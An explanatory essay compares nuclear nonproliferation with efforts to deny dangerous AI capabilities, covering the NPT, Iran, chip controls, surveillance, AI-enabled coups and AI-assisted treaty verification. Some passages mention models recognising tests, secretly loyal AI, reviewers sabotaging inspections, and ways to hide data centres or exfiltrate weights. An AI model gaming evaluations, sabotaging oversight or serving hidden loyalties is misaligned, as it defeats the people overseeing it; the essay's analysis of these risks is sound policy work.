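Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reports that John F. Kennedy, as a presidential candidate in 1960, warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, but only five did. *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that in March 1963, as president, he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, and thought there could be as many as 25 during the 1970s. By 1975 there were at most seven: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. Pakistan and North Korea came later, bringing the total to nine today. South Africa also built a few bombs but then dismantled them.

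Kennedy's numbers make the outcome look better than it was, because he was describing what might happen if efforts to ban nuclear tests kept failing. He was answering a reporter's question about years of failed talks on a test ban (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1963).

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired weapons they could deliver. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launches.) The count leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil after 1991 but never had operational control of them (Our World in Data, *Country position on nuclear weapons*, 2024). About two thirds of the countries that considered a bomb never got one, but more than half of those that launched a programme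 did.

The spread of nuclear weapons also slowed. Six of the ten countries had the bomb before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and only four have acquired it in the 56 years since. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one. This is the most encouraging part of the record for supporters of AI denial, because small groups are the attackers they most want to stop.

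### How governments kept the number down

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Most power stations use fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90%. Enriching uranium to that level takes a plant with thousands of *centrifuges*, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant. Countries that sell nuclear equipment agree on what to withhold, track shipments, and measure quantities before and after transit.

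Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check that civilian material stays in civilian use. They count, seal and film it so that they can account for it from one visit to the next.

The NPT gave countries a reason to accept this. Those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those with weapons promised to pursue disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). All parties kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty now has 191 parties, but it started out weak, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence". Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all had active weapons programmes and stayed out, and four of them went on to build bombs.

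Governments also tried to reduce other states' reasons for wanting a bomb. The United States promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany. When South Korea and Taiwan started weapons work anyway, it threatened to withdraw its support, and they stopped. Against hostile states, governments used sanctions and sometimes sabotage. The best-known example of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010.

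After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons in Russia through the Nunn–Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as evidence that rivals will help each other keep dangerous things away from third parties.

### How much credit the treaty deserves

More than 180 of the NPT's parties have no nuclear weapons, but this is weak evidence that the treaty works, because only 31 countries are known to have considered building them. Most of the others could not have afforded a bomb or had no enemy that made one necessary. Countries that never wanted a bomb also gave up the least by joining, so comparing members with non-members would make the treaty look effective even if it did nothing.

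Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu accounted for how likely each country was to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found that members were less likely to seek weapons. Matthew Kroenig found that countries that received help with uranium enrichment, plutonium or bomb design were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, so withholding such help seems to limit proliferation too.

Sanctions have the same selection problem in reverse. They often look ineffective because governments impose them mostly on countries that have already decided to put up with them. Nicholas Miller argues that most of their effect comes from the threat, which deters countries from starting a weapons program if they depend on American trade and protection. If he is right, most of the successes are hard to observe because sanctions were never imposed.

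These estimates come from a few dozen countries, and the mechanisms overlapped. South Korea had an American security guarantee, faced an American threat and joined the treaty, all within a few years, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed. But technical barriers clearly don't explain everything. About thirty countries have at some time had a plant or laboratory that could make bomb material, and two thirds of them never built a weapon. The regime's success also depended heavily on countries that could have built a bomb but preferred not to.

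### The Khan network and North Korea

Secrecy about how to build a nuclear bomb failed early. Soviet spies passed on designs from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the first one, and the American monopoly lasted four years. In Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that AI companies could not rely on a long secret lead for last-minute safety work, since the key ideas would leak even under security as strict as the Manhattan Project's.

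The worst later leak came from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch company that helped develop European centrifuges. He took the designs home and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of foreign businessmen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network broke up after investigators seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003. Investigators later found digital bomb designs on the computers of Khan's Swiss associates, and nobody can be sure how many other copies exist.

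Libya had bought centrifuge parts and warhead drawings, but it was still years away from a bomb when it gave up its weapons program in December 2003. It lacked the engineers and factories to build a working enrichment plant from what it had bought. Leaked designs mainly saved time for states that were already capable of using them, such as Pakistan.

A thief with stolen model weights is in a much better position than Libya was, because the weights are the finished product. A leaked training method is a closer AI counterpart to Khan's drawings, since it helps only someone with the compute to use it.

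North Korea shows that a determined state can get nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop it. It joined the NPT in 1985 and started up the reactor that made its first plutonium the following year. It then clashed with inspectors, agreed in 1994 to freeze the reactor, disputed that deal with the United States, and left the treaty in 2003. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Sanctions have made the country poorer but have not persuaded it to give up its weapons, and a military strike was never attractive because North Korean artillery can hit Seoul.

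North Korea still took twenty years to get from a reactor to a nuclear test. If denial could hold back a dangerous AI capability for that long, few people would call it a failure. But denial failed permanently in North Korea, and governments have partly stopped contesting that outcome. At the NPT's 2026 review conference, the conference president dropped a paragraph about North Korea's weapons from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

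### Iran and the treaty since 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Before the attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms per bomb, it would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

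Inspectors don't know where Iran's uranium is. Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites, and in the latest quarter they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. They have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

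A second war began on 28 February 2026 and has not been settled. Iran told the UN nuclear agency in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Iran also refuses to send its uranium abroad. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes a debate in Tehran about leaving the treaty.

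The bombing probably delayed an Iranian weapon, and Iran is not known to have built one. But it also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme, so the use of force undermined inspection. The same could happen with AI. A missile strike can destroy a data centre without revealing whether copies of a model were moved out beforehand, and a government that expects strikes has good reason to keep inspectors away.

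The treaty is under strain. Its review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. The main obstacle was that the United States insisted on, and Iran rejected, a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then also blocked a procedural text on strengthening the review process. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". He may be right, but every party's obligations stay in force without a final document, and no country left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The parties will hold their next review in 2031.

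### Where AI differs from the bomb

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a given AI capability takes less and less of its scarce material, compute. Toner's thought experiment imagines a bomb that likewise needs ever less uranium. Suppose that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 today and that the requirement falls tenfold every year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for the compute needed to reach a fixed AI capability. After six years, 25 milligrams would be enough. A tonne of ordinary soil contains about 3 grams of uranium, of which about 21 milligrams is uranium-235, so a cubic metre of garden soil would contain the raw material for a bomb. If the requirement fell threefold a year instead, reaching that point would take less than 13 years.

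Real uranium did not behave like this, because physics sets a minimum amount for a chain reaction. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI, and there may not be one above the power of a gaming computer. The nuclear record does contain a mild version of Toner's scenario. Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, replacing enormous plants that used many times as much electricity. Khan sold centrifuges, and inspectors are now unable to find the ones at Isfahan. Given how much trouble that one improvement caused, a similar one every year would be very hard to survive.

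The second difference is that AI models can be copied. A gang can share a model and still have it, whereas a country that gives away a bomb has one fewer, and the recipient cannot make another from it.

AI's civilian uses are also much harder to separate from its dangerous ones. Power stations can run on uranium enriched to 4%, far below the 90% used in weapons, so the NPT could offer countries electricity without the bomb. But an AI system that can find vulnerabilities in a hospital's software for the hospital can also find them for criminals. Most countries never wanted a nuclear weapon, so the nuclear regime had to restrain a few dozen at most. AI denial would have to restrain almost everyone, because nearly every government and large company wants the most capable AI it can get.

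Larger AI systems are easier to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily spot an undeclared data centre, which seems right for a frontier cluster that draws as much power as a city. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear analogy call AI digital and difficult to detect, which also seems right for a model running on a few machines.

The comparison of harm is less one-sided. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while most misuse of a hacking model would be far less deadly. But although nine states have nuclear weapons, nobody has used one in war since 1945, in large part because a government that did so would expect retaliation, which an anonymous gang has less reason to fear. If a model can guide novices through making a pathogen, one failure to keep it from attackers could give that ability to thousands of people whom nobody can deter.

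### Chips as enriched uranium

The best argument for the precedent is that nonproliferation succeeded without controlling knowledge. Physicists all over the world understand roughly how a bomb works, but governments controlled one physical input needed to build it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that advanced chips are such an input for AI. In the analyses they cite, the compute that goes into a model has a correlation of over 95% with its benchmark performance.

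Chips may be easier to control than uranium in some ways. Unlike uranium, they could be built to transmit their location. Inspectors could use sealed cameras to confirm that declared chips are still in a data centre, and could verify that old ones have been destroyed. Chips also become outdated in a few years, while enriched uranium keeps for millions, so a state that relied on smuggled chips would have to keep smuggling them.

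The case against this is that chips are more like centrifuges, because they are the machines that make the dangerous product, in this case the trained model. Nuclear inspectors monitor centrifuges but also measure the uranium they enrich, and nobody can count the copies of a model file. The high correlation between compute and capability adds little support, because it compares models built with broadly similar methods, and better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability.

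Both arguments seem sound, but they concern different targets. The nuclear precedent is a reasonable guide for frontier training runs, which are few and need large data centres. Inspection could work much as it does for enrichment plants, if the governments concerned let inspectors in.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in Hatz's account, attribute the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Boudreaux doubts that the United States and China will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an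 idea of what stability would mean. To China, American chip controls look more like the Baruch Plan than the NPT, because they restrict China and offer it nothing in return. "Chips for Peace", a proposal in the review, tries to correct this by having the countries that hold the chips share the benefits of AI with others.

Governments could copy very little from the nuclear record to control small models. Inspectors would face the same problem as the police in Toner's uranium analogy, who after a few years would have to search every garden. Governments might still restrict the physical materials an attack requires, such as the synthetic DNA for a pathogen, as they do nuclear materials, but hacking requires only a computer and an unpatched target.

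## The surveillance and concentrated power that reliable denial needs

If a dangerous capability needs only common materials, a government that wants to deny it to everyone has to watch everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described what that surveillance might involve and why people might one day accept it. His argument is about technology in general, and it covers any AI system that would let a few people kill millions.

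### Easy nukes

Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. The US government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves.

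After bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, and executed people on the spot for keeping the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, society falls apart until nobody can build a bomb any more.

His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

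- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everybody condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive minority, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. The threat of punishment would not stop them. He concludes that a general solution needs *preventive policing*, which catches anyone who starts preparing an attack, and *global governance*, which makes every state take part. One country that refused to monitor its citizens could become a refuge for people planning a pandemic.

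Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The hypothesis also justifies less restriction of AI than it may seem to. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen might meet his definition, but one that helps a gang extort money from hospitals falls far short of it. Anyone who wants extreme surveillance to stop the gang therefore needs a different argument.

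### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very intensive policing could look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to the cloud. AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" looks at the video and can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. Encryption would not help a gang, because the cameras would see everything its members typed.

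Bostrom calculates that if the cost of surveillance fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't predict when this will happen, but he thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself at that price by preventing ordinary crime.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. Such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government would create a single point of failure, since a bad ideology that took hold there might never lose power. Bostrom does not weigh these risks against the benefits, and he says explicitly that he offers no overall judgement.

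A panopticon would take many years to build, but an attack could come with only hours or days of warning. Governments might therefore build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, which Bostrom admits would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks the risk might still be worth taking, and that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He would start with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

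### From data centres to graphics cards

AI denial would start much further from people's private lives. At the frontier, inspectors mostly have to watch large buildings. Epoch AI, a research organisation with no inspection powers, tracks 99 large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and other public information. The one with the most compute, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s, and only one other site exceeds a million. In September 2026, when the list had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that they held 44% of the world's AI compute.

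Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Governments could therefore cover much of the frontier by regulating these five companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that many clusters serve users who connect from elsewhere, so governments would also need the companies' customer records.

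There are thousands of smaller clusters besides the largest sites. Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, an older database, lists over 500, but in March 2025 it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. If the missing clusters are about as large on average as the listed ones, the total is 2,500 to 5,000. It is probably higher, since small clusters are the easiest to overlook.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would set a far lower limit for unmonitored clusters. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The institute's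 main worry is that AI much smarter than people would drive them extinct.

At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a hidden cluster of that size would take a long time. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections on demand to find larger clusters.

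That search could be very large. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Those not owned by the five largest companies would be enough for about 270,000 clusters of 16. Most of those chips are presumably in big data centres too, but inspectors would have to confirm that.

The last step is to monitor individual graphics cards. Peddie (2026) reports in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* that manufacturers shipped 12.5 million of them for PCs in the second quarter of 2026, and expects 193 million to be in use by 2030. In *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, Peddie (2026) forecasts 3 billion PC graphics processors of all kinds by the end of 2029, including the weaker ones in ordinary computers.

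Each year, more of these machines can run a useful model. Puri found that the size of the open model needed to reach one particular benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year. Training would also take fewer chips. By the cost formula given earlier, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would need only 16 in about four years if *k* is 10, or in about eight years if *k* is 3. A government that still wanted to deny the same capability would have to monitor what people do on their own computers, which is a large step towards the panopticon.

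### Invasive, ineffective and brittle

Toner calls serious long-term denial ineffective and invasive, and a falling threshold makes both problems worse. Suppose 193 million people each own one graphics card, and software flags dangerous use with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%. The software would wrongly flag about 193,000 people, while an attacker who disabled it might escape notice.

Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution to technological risks. She asks those who want only a short delay to say so clearly, because listeners will otherwise assume they support such surveillance too.

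The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a different objection in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. If one technical breakthrough made models much cheaper to train, denial could collapse, and a society that had relied on denial would suffer more for having neglected its other defences.

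Hendrycks and colleagues propose chip controls, weight security and safeguards as instruments of denial, but these don't back each other up very well, because an attacker needs only one open route. If each had an independent 90% chance of keeping its own route closed, all three routes would stay closed only 73% of the time. Defences against an actual attack, by contrast, can work in sequence, so three independent defences that each stop half of all attacks would together let through only one in eight.

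The brittleness argument is strongest for a fixed level of capability. Kapoor and Narayanan write that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium. That seems too strong for the frontier, where advanced chips come close to being one. A breakthrough that made training cheaper would let others copy today's models, but the developers with the most chips could use it to build better ones.

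Kapoor and Narayanan also expect denial to require increasingly strict measures. They are most wary of restrictions that address harms no one has demonstrated, burden people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They ask where supporters of denial would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict AI researchers' movement between countries. The worry is plausible, since the treaty by Scher and colleagues would also prohibit some AI research and have inspectors interview people to enforce the ban.

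Encryption is their main historical example. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later governments rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Supporters of denial can also take some comfort from the example, because it shows that a democracy can give up such powers after claiming them.

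### Who holds the only powerful AI

Successful denial leaves open who still has the technology. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate, but AI that can do their work removes that check.

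They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to that person. Someone could train a secret loyalty into systems that others then use in the army or the civil service. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. Denial contributes most directly to the third danger, since it aims to keep capable AI away from most people. In a note to his paper, Bostrom imagines an AI police force that could reliably suppress any resistance.

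Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments set rules against using AI for coups, audit models for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several parties. Sharing access conflicts with strict denial, but much less if the parties are bodies such as a legislature, the courts and independent auditors rather than the general public.

The risk of concentrated power also depends heavily on whether those who enforce denial must obey it. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop the United States and China from building more powerful AI themselves. If nobody has AI that can replace an army, nobody can use it to take over a country. A government that keeps building such AI while denying it to everyone else creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

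### Ways to limit the power of the inspectors

Governments could protect most people's privacy by monitoring only large amounts of compute. Under the draft treaty, anyone could still keep 16 H100s at home and train small models on them without permission. But a gang can run a downloaded model on less than that, so the limit that protects privacy would also leave the gang able to use the model.

Technology might also let inspectors check compliance while learning less about the people they check. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which the system operates only if several independent parties agree. Each official would see only the information needed for a decision, with names removed where possible. For AI, a tamper-resistant mechanism on each chip might report whether the chip was training a new model or running an existing one, ideally without revealing the weights or the customers'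 data.

Nobody has shown that privacy-preserving mechanisms work well enough. Scher and colleagues want their coalition to develop them but would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Toner calls the early research on privacy-preserving hardware intriguing. She is pessimistic about using such chip features against terrorists but thinks they could help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Even with a perfect mechanism, somebody would have to decide which uses to forbid, and a government could misuse that authority without seeing private data.

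International control could prevent one country from abusing the inspections. In the draft treaty, an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China makes the decisions. Each of the two can verify compliance for itself, which would make it harder for either to run a secret project. But this arrangement would also give two governments great influence over everybody else's computing, and it would not stop a leader from seizing power in either country. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current course is riskier.

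The remaining safeguard is a time limit. Toner would accept delaying open releases by a year or two, but Scher and colleagues say their halt might last for decades. Bostrom quotes a warning that a surveillance system would be difficult to dismantle once it existed, even if officials had used it scrupulously for years. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, so a government could always find a new reason to keep its powers. An expiry date is most credible when the delay is short and inspectors visit only data centres, because there is then little to dismantle.

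### Whether outmatching avoids these problems

Outmatching attackers requires much less surveillance than denying them unrestricted AI over the long term. A hospital that defends itself with better AI has to monitor its own network, but no one has to monitor what other people run on their graphics cards.

Outmatching attackers does much less to solve the problem of concentrated power, because it also rewards whoever has the strongest AI. A government whose AI could defeat every criminal's AI could probably also use it against an opposition party or a newspaper. The five largest owners increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while developers were still free to publish capable open-weight models. The owners rent much of that compute to other companies, so their share overstates their control, but compute can evidently become more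 concentrated without strict denial.

Defenders could reduce the danger of concentrated power by sharing the strongest models widely, including with courts, newspapers and hospitals. But each additional user creates another chance for a jailbreak or a leak. And if the developers keep the weights, users still depend on those developers and on the governments that regulate them, as defenders found when Anthropic disabled its newest models in June 2026.

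Resilience avoids both problems better than either strategy, since a hospital with offline backups needs neither information about its attackers nor the best AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together. A president, by contrast, can restrict a few AI companies with a single order.

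## Using aligned AI to enforce the denial

Checking every large cluster, every chip shipment and perhaps every AI researcher would take an enormous number of inspectors. Some people who expect AI to become far more capable than humans would give this work to AI. They propose that whoever first builds a powerful, trustworthy system should use it mainly to stop others from building untrustworthy ones.

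### The pivotal act and the deployment problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. He says a careful developer can't prevent this by holding back or by building something weak and harmless, because chips are widely available and methods keep spreading. He expects that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be too. He concludes that the leader has to use an aligned system for a *pivotal act*, a very large task that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned one.

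Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the processors that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take. He also argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because any system strong enough to stop every rival is strong enough to be dangerous.

In the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, analysed the *AI deployment problem*, his term for the question of when to build and use powerful AI if nobody knows how safe it will be or how close others are to having it. He imagines a company, Magma, that could build such AI within a year and has six months to two years before anyone else catches up. Magma faces "action risk", the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe, and "inaction risk", the risk that a less careful developer causes one while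 Magma holds back. He also imagines an international agency that tracks AI projects and might be anything from a charity to a treaty body.

Once Magma has aligned systems, it and the agency use them to detect dangerous projects, enforce agreements, repair security holes and improve alignment methods. The agency might reserve the most advanced products for states that accept monitoring, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Force is a last resort, so Karnofsky's enforcer can be much less powerful than Yudkowsky's, as long as most governments cooperate.

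### Finding undeclared data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the enforcement of an AI treaty into three jobs: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls.

Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may not reliably spot smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings, and that even large ones sometimes keep chillers and substations indoors. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is 625 times the size that the draft treaty described earlier would let anyone keep unmonitored.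 In a day or two, it could carry out a training run of the size the treaty bans.

An AI could examine every satellite image of a country and compare them with permits, sales records and electricity use, which no human staff could do. Searches so far suggest that this would help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of 20.2 million frontier chips but had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI's list of sites has since grown to cover nearly half of the world's AI compute, which shows that patient work with public records can locate more of them.

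But an AI analyst has little evidence to work with when an owner keeps no public records and uses an ordinary warehouse. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that someone could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though maintenance would be very hard, and that ordinary industrial buildings are a much easier hiding place. Even after inspectors find a site, they may not be able to tell who is using it, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out. No public test seems to have measured how many hidden sites an AI would find.

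### Checking declared training runs

AI can help more at sites whose owners let inspectors in. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) proposes that an AI read all the code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance. Human inspectors couldn't keep up with the volume, and they would learn the organisations' secrets.

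Programmers already use AI reviewers such as Claude Code Review, so the basic ability exists. But these tools look for bugs and security flaws, and nobody has shown that they would catch a developer trying to disguise a forbidden training run. Scher also wants proof that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewer resists jailbreaks and isn't sabotaging the inspection.

Inspectors also need to know that the code they reviewed is the code that ran. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025): security features inside chips, taps on the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and spying. They think states could eventually become confident about uses of thousands of chips over several months. For now, a cheat could probably get round the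 three technical methods.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a design for one missing part, a gateway that checks a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides have to trust. A small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In the meantime, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would often use physical inspection in place of the missing technology, which is more intrusive but requires no new inventions.

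### Tracking chips

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about new chips, because so few companies can make the parts. Besides TSMC, the supply depends on three makers of high-bandwidth memory and on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and this would still work if a violation required only a few chips.

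AI could compare customs declarations, contracts and payments for every shipment rather than just a sample. These records contain traces of smuggling, such as the odd prices of servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia, and today's models can read them. But the main obstacle may be what officials do with the results, as the Megaspeed case suggests.

A government can also make the companies that run data centres do some of the checking. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. American law could require those companies to check their customers in countries where the US government has no inspectors.

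### Hardening weight security

The best evidence that AI can already help is in weight security. Cathedral's test of Anthropic showed that AI can find ways into a fairly well-defended company, and Hugging Face's response to its intruder showed that AI can trace what an attacker did. AI can do both every night, which a human team can't. But thieves have the same tools, and people still have to make many of the repairs.

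Some of the best protection, such as the limits on outgoing data that RAND described, doesn't need AI. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that if only 5 kilobits a second can leak out of a data centre, copying a model with 70 billion weights takes over three years. Copying one ten times as large would take over thirty years.

### Watching for restricted research

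A lasting halt would have to cover research as well as chips, so Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers comply. Many are old methods, such as interviews, search warrants and rewards for whistleblowers, but two of the most useful would rely on AI.

Aligned AI could help enforce the denial in two ways. The first is to have classifiers read what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer, and flag forbidden research. AI companies already run such classifiers against other kinds of misuse. Adding AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the classifiers cover everything would be hard. The second is to review every large training run on monitored chips for previously unknown methods. A secret group might discover a method on a small cluster, but it could not use it on a large monitored one without being noticed.

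Scher adds layers of prevention. The "first line of defense" is to stop anyone from developing AI that can automate restricted research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and capping scores on tests of AI research. The second is to keep such systems from spreading if someone builds them anyway, through better security and limits on publishing weights. States would also try to keep today's methods and data secret, which would delay a covert project but give no lasting assurance.

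These layers are hard to combine with an AI inspector. A reviewer that can recognise a new training method in someone else's code must understand AI research very well, so the first line of defence might forbid building it. States would then have to exempt the enforcer, rely on existing models, or accept a worse reviewer.

Scher is frank about what nobody can verify yet:

- **Secret data centres.** Scher considers these the most difficult problem, because monitoring works only on chips that inspectors know about.
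- **Small clusters.** Developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.
- **The limits of a model's ability.** Tests can show that a model is able to do something, but a low score doesn't prove that it can't, especially as models get better at recognising tests.

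Automating AI research could make covert projects much harder to find. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find one, and both rely on people inside the project who might talk. A project in which AI does the research may need very few people. On the other hand, prison sentences would deter most human researchers. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

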